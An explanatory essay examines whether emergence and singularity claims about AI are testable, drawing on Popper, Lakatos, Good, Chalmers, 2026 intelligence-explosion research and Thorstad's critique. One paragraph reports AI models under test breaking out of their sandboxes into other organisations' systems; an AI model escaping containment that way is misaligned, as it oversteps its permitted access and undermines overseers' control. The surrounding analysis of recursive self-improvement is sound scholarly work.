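# Are emergence and singularity claims about AI testable science or myth?

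## What the claims say and what would make them testable

Discussions of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often combine two ideas, emergence and the singularity. Emergence is the idea that larger AI systems, built with more computing power and training data, gain abilities that nobody could foresee from smaller ones. The singularity is the idea that AI will at some point take over the work of improving AI, that each improvement will speed up the next, and that change will then become too fast for people to foresee or control. Either idea could be true without the other. The term "emergence" came to AI from physics and philosophy, and "singularity" came from mathematics by way of science fiction. Some researchers treat these claims as hypotheses that evidence will settle, others as statements too vague to settle, and others as a modern myth. Judging between these views requires knowing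 what each claim asserts and which observation would contradict it.

### The statements of 2026

In 2026 several heads of AI companies began to speak of the singularity in the present tense. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May by telling the audience they stood at the "foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, in an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further on a podcast in July, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made the same claim that summer and repeated it on X on 22 November, writing "Unequivocal super intelligence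 has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

No observation could show Hassabis's statement to be wrong. If the word means the era we are in, a speaker in 1926 could have used it just as well, whatever machines could do then. He came closer to a measurable claim in a July essay, where he estimated that the impact of AI could be "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. The Industrial Revolution is usually said to have lasted about a century, so his estimate would put ten times its effect into about ten years. To check it, an economist would still have to choose a measure of impact and a starting year.

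Altman's claim is hard to test for a different reason, because it gives observers no single event to look for. In the ABC News report, Max Zahn explained the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, but the remarks he quoted from Altman mention no such threshold. In the same podcast, Altman described progress as an exponential curve with no single defining moment, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. His June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", is easier to test. In it he forecast AI systems capable of novel scientific insights by 2026 and robots doing physical tasks in the real world by 2027. People can argue over what counts as a novel insight, but they can look for one by the stated date.

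Musk was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced that he had proved it together with Anthropic's model Claude. In his reply Musk identified no model and offered no evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) pointed out. Alpöge released his proof as some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check an argument step by step. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library checked that the code stated the right hypothesis, compiled and proved what it was meant to prove. Any of these checks could have found a fault. The organisations said they were confident, though no readable account of the argument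 existed yet. Nobody can run a comparable check on Musk's claim that "the singularity has arrived", because nobody has specified how one proof would lead to that conclusion. When the AI researcher Yann LeCun disputed the post, he had to supply his own tests, among them fully autonomous driving, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) recounted.

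In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued that people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight, because from any point on an exponential curve the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. He is right about the mathematics. Sliding an exponential curve along the time axis has the same effect as stretching it vertically, so the curve has no special point at which it "takes off", however steep it feels. A claim that people can check only in hindsight may still be a good empirical claim, provided that someone has written down beforehand what to look for.

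### Emergence

Philip Anderson's 1972 article in *Science*, "More Is Different", gave the modern discussion of emergence its slogan. Anderson, a physicist, accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that a person who knew the laws could therefore reconstruct how large systems behave. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The molecule turns itself inside out billions of times a second, so over time neither orientation predominates, as the symmetry of the laws leads physicists to expect. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly. A sugar molecule of some forty atoms obeys the same laws but does not flip on any timescale that matters, so it stays left-handed or right-handed.

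Ross McKenzie, a physicist at the University of Queensland, also defines emergence by novelty in his review *Emergence* (2025). A system has an emergent property when its individual parts do not have that property. A lump of gold is shiny, for example, though a gold atom is not. McKenzie considers other traits that writers have associated with emergence, including unpredictability, irreducibility, discontinuity and self-organisation, and concludes that nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Gas pressure shows that an emergent property can be predictable. No single molecule has a pressure, so pressure is emergent in McKenzie's sense, yet physicists have calculated it from the motion of molecules since the nineteenth century.

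Philosophers have cared more about what can be derived from a system's parts. Mark Bedau, in "Weak Emergence" (1997), called a property weakly emergent if it can be derived from the behaviour of the parts, but only by simulating the system step by step. He took examples from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Five live cells arranged as the R-pentomino keep changing for 1,103 steps before settling into a stable pattern, and the practical way to find this out is to run the simulation. David Chalmers (2006) called a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the parts. Bedau thought strong emergence was logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", while Chalmers thought there was exactly one clear case, consciousness.

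The ordinary abilities of AI systems are hardly candidates for strong emergence. A language model, a program trained to predict text, is a very large calculation, and anyone with the hardware can derive its output by carrying the calculation out. It remains open whether there is a shorter way to the answer than running the model. One successful derivation would refute a claim of either weak or strong emergence, but no number of failed attempts can confirm one, because a cleverer person might still succeed unless someone proves the shortcut impossible.

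AI researchers mostly use "emergence" in a different sense, which Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues established in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition compares small models with large ones, whereas Anderson and McKenzie compare a whole with its parts, and a small model is not a part of a large one. It also includes unpredictability, which McKenzie leaves out of his definition.

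Suppose four models, each ten times larger than the last, all score zero on a task. A researcher who extends the line expects the fifth model to score zero too, but it scores 60 per cent. The ability is emergent by the 2022 definition, but that result depends on the researcher's choice of score, curve and measure of size. Another researcher with a finer score might have predicted the rise. "Emergent" in this sense describes a relation between a model and a forecasting method, so a claim of emergence is testable as long as the researcher states the method.

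Many authors call any behaviour that nobody designed "emergent", without comparing models of different sizes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), for instance, describes "emergent, quasi-introspective behaviors" in current models, meaning signs that the models monitor their own processing. The phrase does not refer to a comparison between sizes. Readers who see "emergent" in an AI paper should first check whether it compares the model with smaller ones.

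### Singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is no longer well defined, typically because it goes to infinity. The version that matters for AI comes from a simple growth equation. Let A be some quantity, such as the efficiency of AI software, and suppose it grows at a rate of k times A to the power p, where k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. If p is 1, growth is exponential and A is finite on every date. If p is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. For example, if A starts at 1, k is 0.1 per year and p is 2, A reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and becomes infinite at ten years. If p is 1 instead, A is only about 2.7 after ten years. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail by the date it gives for the singularity. But that date is still definite, and people can try to estimate p.

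The use of "singularity" to describe human history began with the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching singularity, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term with his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". He argued that once minds greater than human drive events, the models people use to predict the future will stop working. He expected this change between 2005 and 2030, so his prediction can be proved wrong. But he also wrote, in a passage that Live Science reprints, that the event setting it off would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", so a lack of warning signs does not count as evidence against him.

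Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, uses "singularity" for the outcome of steadily accelerating change. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he extrapolated the falling cost of computation and set the date at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. His trend lines are exponential or somewhat steeper, and none has a mathematical singularity. He also describes the world after the singularity in detail, which fits poorly with Vinge's view that it can't be predicted.

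In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He did not use the word "singularity" or base his argument on a growth curve. The explosion he described could happen and then stop well short of anything Kurzweil or Vinge describes.

Zhang and colleagues describe the singularity as a supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives it. They grade self-improvement on a scale borrowed from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the bottom level, a program merely alters its own code, as some viruses do. At the middle level, a system improves its performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Only top-level systems improve their way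 of improving. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level, and that almost all current self-improving language models belong in the middle. The scale is useful because it replaces the claim "AI is improving itself", which is true of much software, with a narrower question on which researchers can gather evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also show how hard it is to turn a threshold into a measurement. Von Neumann had proposed that machines that build machines have a critical size of "complication", below which each generation is simpler than its parent and above which the process can become explosive. By analogy, Zhang and colleagues suggest that lasting self-improvement requires a system that can form, reach and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. They concede that no single number measures a language model's complexity, so they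 describe the threshold by what a system can do. They also prove, within their formal setting, that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. Engineers can still test particular changes on particular tasks, as existing systems do, but the result depends on which tasks they choose.

### Tests for a claim

Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), proposed that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He pointed out that a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans proves it. Conversely, one sighting proves "somewhere there is a black swan", but no search, however long, refutes it.

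"The singularity will happen some day" has the same logical form as "a black swan exists somewhere", and refuting it would mean waiting forever. A deadline fixes this, because "by 2045" becomes false on 1 January 2046 if nothing has happened. Altman's and Musk's statements need no deadline, because "We are in the singularity" is a claim about the present. But they still fail Popper's requirement, because neither speaker has given a criterion for being in a singularity. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the same complaint, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Adding a date to a claim that has no criterion would not make it testable.

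Popper's rule is too strict for two common kinds of claim, probabilistic forecasts and conditional claims. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build his machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is evidence against his forecast but doesn't strictly contradict it, since unlikely things happen. Researchers can test probabilistic forecasts when a forecaster has made many of them, by checking, for example, whether about 60 per cent of the events given a 60 per cent chance took place. Good's central argument is conditional, because it holds that an explosion follows *if* such a machine exists. Nobody can observe whether that is true until the machine exists, but researchers can test the steps in between, for example by estimating from past data how much extra progress has come from extra research effort.

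The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because every prediction also rests on side assumptions about instruments, conditions and background theory. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 and held that a person can keep any statement if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Reactions to an event in the summer of 2026 show how this happens. AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their closed environments and into other organisations' systems, and Musk counted such hacks among the signs of the singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the test environments were badly set up and that the episode had no bearing on superintelligence. Musk's reading depends on the side assumption that only an extraordinary system could have got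 out. Crowcroft rejects that assumption, so the event doesn't change his opinion.

Emergence claims are just as easy to defend against contrary evidence. When a larger model fails at a task it was expected to have learned, a defender can blame the wording of the question. When a small model succeeds, a defender can suspect that the answers were in its training data. Some of these excuses will be correct, so it would be a mistake to prohibit them all.

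In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes over time. Each programme has a core that its supporters protect and side assumptions that they adjust. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if its supporters only ever revise it after the event. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and an observer saw it that Christmas. By Lakatos's standard, someone can reasonably move the predicted date of a singularity from 2030 to 2040 if the revised account also implies something new that can be checked before 2040. To meet a demanding version of this standard, people who claim emergence would name the task, the score and the amount of computing power before anyone trains the model. Those who predict an intelligence explosion would state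 how much faster progress should run once AI does a given share of the research.

Lakatos's standard is the most useful of these for AI because it allows supporters to be wrong about details but still requires them to make risky predictions. Its drawback is that Lakatos gave no time limit after which a degenerating programme should be abandoned, so the verdict is always a matter of degree.

### Myth

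Scholars of myth, from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski to the philosopher Mary Midgley, use the word for a shared story that gives events a meaning and guides what people do, whether or not it is true. Calling the singularity a myth in this sense does not mean it is false, and the same claim can be testable as one person uses it and a myth as another does. Calling it a myth also requires evidence, but of a different kind: how people use the story, what they justify with it, and whether they keep telling it unchanged after its predicted dates have passed.

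The table shows what each version of the two claims commits its author to. An entry of "none" under "date" is a flaw in a prediction but not in a definition, because a definition doesn't forecast anything.

| Version | Quantity | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence as novelty (Anderson, McKenzie) | None in general; the property differs from case to case | The whole has a property that its parts lack | None |
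| Weak emergence (Bedau) | None | Only step-by-step simulation yields the result | None |
| Strong emergence (Chalmers) | None | No deduction from the parts, even in principle | None |
| Emergent ability (Wei and colleagues) | Score on a task, set against model size | None in general; researchers read it off each task's curve | None |
| Mathematical singularity | The growing quantity A | Growth exponent above 1 | Follows from the equation |
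| Recursive self-improvement in the full sense (Yampolskiy, Zhang and colleagues) | None agreed | The system improves its way of improving | None |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | None | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual task | Probably before the end of the twentieth century |
| Limit on prediction (Vinge) | None | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Machine intelligence relative to all human intelligence | A billion times | 2045 |
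| "Foothills" (Hassabis) | Loosely, the impact of the Industrial Revolution | Ten times the impact at ten times the speed | None |
| "In the singularity" (Altman, Musk) | None | None | Now |

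## The case that these are ordinary empirical hypotheses

Claims about emergent abilities are easier to defend as ordinary science than claims about an intelligence explosion. Researchers have often trained models of several sizes, given them the same tasks and compared the scores. They still disagree about what the scores show, but they can investigate the question without waiting for an unprecedented event. No intelligence explosion has ever happened, so people who treat it as a hypothesis break the claim into steps and ask which steps depend on facts about the world.

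### Good's argument

Most of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is about how a brain might store meaning. The argument for an explosion takes up one paragraph, which comes to five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
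4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is close to one. Step 3 follows from them if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, because a machine better at design than its designers can improve on what they made. No experiment bears on these steps. Whether anybody can build such a machine is an empirical question, and the paragraph assumes that somebody can.

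Step 4 is also empirical, even though Good wrote "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research has to wait for something that AI can't speed up. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of a machine that designs another 10 per cent more intelligent, which designs one 5 per cent more intelligent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good's reasoning requires, but even the hundredth is only about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, treats Good's claim as a question about reinvestment, namely how much a mind gains each time it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

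### Chalmers's restatement

Chalmers separated three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. Somebody will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
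4. AI++ will therefore exist within centuries as well.

Chalmers qualified every line with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

All three premises are empirical, though each depends partly on definitions. To support the premise that there will be AI, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it too. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. They can make a program trained on data more intelligent by improving its training, but making a neuron-by-neuron copy of a human brain more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent than the original.

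Good's argument depends on the step from AI+ to AI++, which Chalmers reduced to a few definitions and one substantive claim. This claim, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought it might fail if there is a ceiling on intelligence, if returns diminish, or if intelligence has little to do with design ability. His main reply to the worry about diminishing returns was that Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person in design ability, helped create the computer. This anecdote does not measure the returns to intelligence. Chalmers also conceded that the argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so "proportionate" means little until somebody chooses a scale.

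Chalmers offered a partial remedy. The argument needs only some ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability, not a general quantity called intelligence. He suggested programming, which researchers can score. The argument also requires programming skill to bring along other abilities that people care about, and researchers can check this too. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

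The same year, Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment*, an attempt to turn talk of the singularity into hypotheses that scholars could examine. The editors distinguished two scenarios that people often confused, superintelligence in software and superintelligence through human enhancement. They printed critical replies to chapters and gave sceptics a part of the book. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argued there that growth which looks exponential always bends into an S-curve. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed that progress slows as machines approach human intelligence. Both proposals are ordinary scientific rivals to Good's hypothesis, since they predict differently shaped curves. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, by contrast, argued for a substantial chance of human-level AI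 before 2100, a claim that leaves little to check before then.

On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher of law John Danaher (2012) distinguished an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. Evidence about the pace of AI research bears directly on the explosion thesis, but is much less relevant to whether the resulting machines would harm people or whether anyone could prevent them.

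### The argument of 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) restates the argument in terms of AI systems that already exist. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and does not use Good's ultraintelligent machine. It concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to manufacture.

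Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. To estimate the size of this workforce, they start from the roughly ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day. They count about 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, based on the number models used in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that future systems with expert-level ability will cost no more to run than today's systems, and nobody can check that yet.

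Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could keep the loop from accelerating:

- **Diminishing returns.** Each advance is harder to find than the last, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The authors ask whether the growing workforce would outpace this, using the returns to research effort, r. Above 1, fully automated research accelerates, and the central estimates they cite run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide margins of error.
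- **Compute and data.** Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and models need data to learn from. The authors call the evidence on compute mixed.
- **Hard-to-automate tasks.** If people still have to do some of the work, their speed may limit everyone else's. The evidence here is a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the problem. Nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation.
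- **Slow processes.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for it. The authors have no direct evidence of how much this would matter.

They conclude that the productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold" for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since companies launched coding agents is about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues warn that both the data and the model behind these figures are very uncertain,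 and that the gain has been rising.

### A chain reaction measured in advance

Nuclear physicists faced a similar problem in 1941, when nobody had made a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further splittings that each one causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi's group built piles of uranium and graphite far too small to sustain a reaction, put a source of neutrons at the bottom and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. From this they calculated k for a pile of unlimited size. Their first result was about 0.87. They improved the materials and the arrangement until k passed 1, and on 2 December 1942 a full-sized pile in Chicago sustained the reaction. The earlier experiments had let them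 test, in parts, the claim that it would.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a comparable number for AI research, the recursive reproduction number. It is the benefit that a gain in an AI system's research ability brings to the productivity of later research, multiplied by the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If the benefit is 1, half of it survives and the rate is 0.4, the number is 1.25, and the effects of a small improvement grow over successive generations of systems. If only 30 per cent survives, the number is 0.75 and the effects fade.

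Under Burtsev's model, rapid progress alone can't show that an explosion has begun. More money, staff or chips can make progress fast while the number stays below 1, and a system just above 1 can look unremarkable at first. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts a November assessment by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. If METR is right, the loop exists, but the finding doesn't show whether the number is above 1.

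Burtsev also shows that looking at one company can mislead. If two laboratories would each score 0.6 on their own, and each gains 0.5 by adopting the other's improvements, together they reach 1.1.

The comparison with uranium is imperfect because the quantities in Burtsev's formula may change with every generation of AI. Fermi could learn about a large pile from a small one because both contained the same materials, whose relevant properties did not change. In Burtsev's model, the number can rise above 1 and later fall back as research gets harder. He gives illustrative scenarios but does not estimate the number's current value. He also notes that existing tests measure parts of the loop but not how much one improvement contributes to the next.

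### What would count against an explosion

For each friction, the table lists a result that would count against an explosion driven by software alone and the data that would help decide.

| Friction | Result that would count against an explosion | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Returns to research effort (r) below 1 | How companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers |
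| Compute | Experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow | How well small experiments predict results at full scale |
| Hard-to-automate tasks | People remain essential to some steps, and those steps set the pace | Which research tasks AI systems still fail at, and how far these delay the rest |
| Slow processes | Training runs keep taking months and hold up each new generation | How much time companies spend waiting for training runs and experiments |

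Chan and colleagues give explicit conditions for two of the obstacles, diminishing returns and compute. Progress fades if r is below 1, and the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with training runs. They give no such condition for tasks that resist automation or for slow processes, so a disappointing result there would be easier to explain away.

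Companies hold most of the data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it. To detect the onset of an explosion, they suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvement in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for much the same figures. Outsiders can already do some checking. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Its objections included the size and framing of a survey on how people used Anthropic's models. But Chan and colleagues admit in an endnote that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one is "tricky" and a matter for future work. Until then, two observers with the same figures could disagree about whether an explosion had started.

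### What AI researchers say

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

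Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews and mentioned computing power as a limit in 11. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants separated carrying out research from having good ideas or judging them, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

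The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds, and 22 participants discussed this or named milestones. A professor proposed 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. A company researcher was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, meaning that a system could complete tasks that take a skilled person a working week, and thought this might need five more doublings at about four months each, which would mean spring 2027. A researcher at a large technology firm would move towards the explosion view if models became better at judging research ideas in fields outside their training. Most of the published milestones are signs that an explosion is coming, and few participants named a result that would make them give up the idea.

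We can't generalize from this study to all AI researchers. Some participants came from the interviewers' own networks or had published on self-improvement, and 157 of the people invited did not take part. One author developed the coding scheme alone, and the team used Claude to sort answers into categories for the charts. The definition participants heard was also muddled. It described each generation of AI as arriving faster than the last, which implies faster-than-exponential growth, but called the result exponential.

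Williams, who considers himself a sceptic, thinks the strongest sceptical arguments in the wider debate concern how fast and how far AI will improve itself, and don't dispute the direction of change. If he is right, better measurements could narrow much of the disagreement.

### The objection about "could"

Chan and colleagues write that "preliminary evidence" suggests an intelligence explosion "could" happen. A critic can reply that nothing would refute this, because if no explosion has happened by 2040, it will still be true that one could have. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers lecture, made a similar complaint about "absent defeaters" in a commentary on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He also objected that Chalmers would not define his terms. Chalmers does define them in the published paper, where he also answers the worry about defeaters. A defeater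 has to stop systems from using a capacity they already have, so Chalmers can't blame one if more intelligent machines turn out to be no better at designing their successors.

Defenders of Chan and colleagues can reply that the claim that a software explosion "could" happen rests on premises that evidence could show to be false. An engineer who says that a bridge could collapse under a 40-tonne lorry is also claiming that something is possible, and other engineers can test that claim by measuring the steel. If better data put r well below 1, Chan and colleagues would lose their main reason for thinking that a software explosion is possible. They also predict that if r stayed at its estimated values and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They use "preliminary" to describe how much evidence they have, and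 they ask for reporting rules that could produce evidence against them.

This reply works better for the parts than for the whole. The paper gives no probability or date for an explosion, and if the software route failed, its authors could still point to improvements in hardware. The paper also lists reasons the true r might be higher than the estimates, such as advances that existing studies leave out, and reasons it might be lower. A defender faced with a low estimate could use only the reasons for raising it. To prevent that, someone would have to settle in advance how to measure software progress, and Chan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to combine its different kinds into one number.

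## The case that the claims are too vague or too weakly supported

A person can think an intelligence explosion is a poor hypothesis while accepting that it is empirical and without calling its believers religious. Some critics complain that people who announce a singularity have not said what they mean. Others think the meaning is clear enough but the evidence is thin.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case that the evidence for a singularity is weak, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, both of which many sceptics dispute. He objects to how fast his opponents expect machines to improve after that.

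### The growth assumption

Thorstad understands the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate as they improve themselves, until they are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. He takes the size of this gap from the hypothesis's defenders. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel required a gap of at least two or three orders of magnitude, and Chalmers compared it to the gap between people and mice.

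Ordinary growth opens such a gap slowly. A thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which leads to a mathematical singularity. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

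Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that such growth would last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and some models treated the rise as hyperbolic. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated in 1960 that the population would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

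His definition is demanding, which limits how widely his conclusion applies. If AI made progress ten times faster for six months, it would fit five years of advances into half a year, and Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion. This would not require anything to become infinite or any machine to be a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Growth can also be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* partly accepts the philosophers' criticism. It finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

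### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad does not argue that such growth is impossible. His five reasons for doubt are meant to show how much evidence its defenders need.

Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before considering the evidence, and says such a claim needs strong evidence to be credible. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research organisation Epoch AI, disputed this starting point in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and people can turn extra output into extra AI workers. Thorstad answered that his paper was about technology, not the economy, and that economists generally regard an economic singularity as a fringe view. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI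 Safety and Security* (2025) describes the economics literature as more divided. It cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review of twelve arguments, which gives even odds that AI will make the economy grow about ten times faster by the end of the century. Their estimate is not independent support for Sevilla, since both men worked at Epoch. Whether the hypothesis counts as extraordinary depends on the theory of growth a reader starts from, and measurements of AI can't settle that on their own.

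Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer. His main example is chip-making, where research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be hard to find whoever was looking. But AI would also add many researchers, and Thorstad agreed on the forum that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle. Later measurements bear more directly on this reason than on his others, because the returns to research effort, r, show whether the added researchers outweigh the growing difficulty. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are above 1, which favours his opponents, but they are very uncertain.

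He also expects bottlenecks. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time became instant and the rest got no faster, the whole process would be only ten times faster. One commenter on the forum, calebp, replied that AI developers can often substitute one input for another. A company short of data can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to produce more. A tenfold limit would also rule out only the growth Thorstad describes, and would still allow the weaker kind of explosion Chan and colleagues have in mind. To find the actual limit, researchers would have to measure which steps of AI research remain slow when AI does the rest.

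Hardware limits are another obstacle. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware to improve more slowly. They are weaker objections to a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on existing chips. Software must have a limit too, but nobody knows how far away it is.

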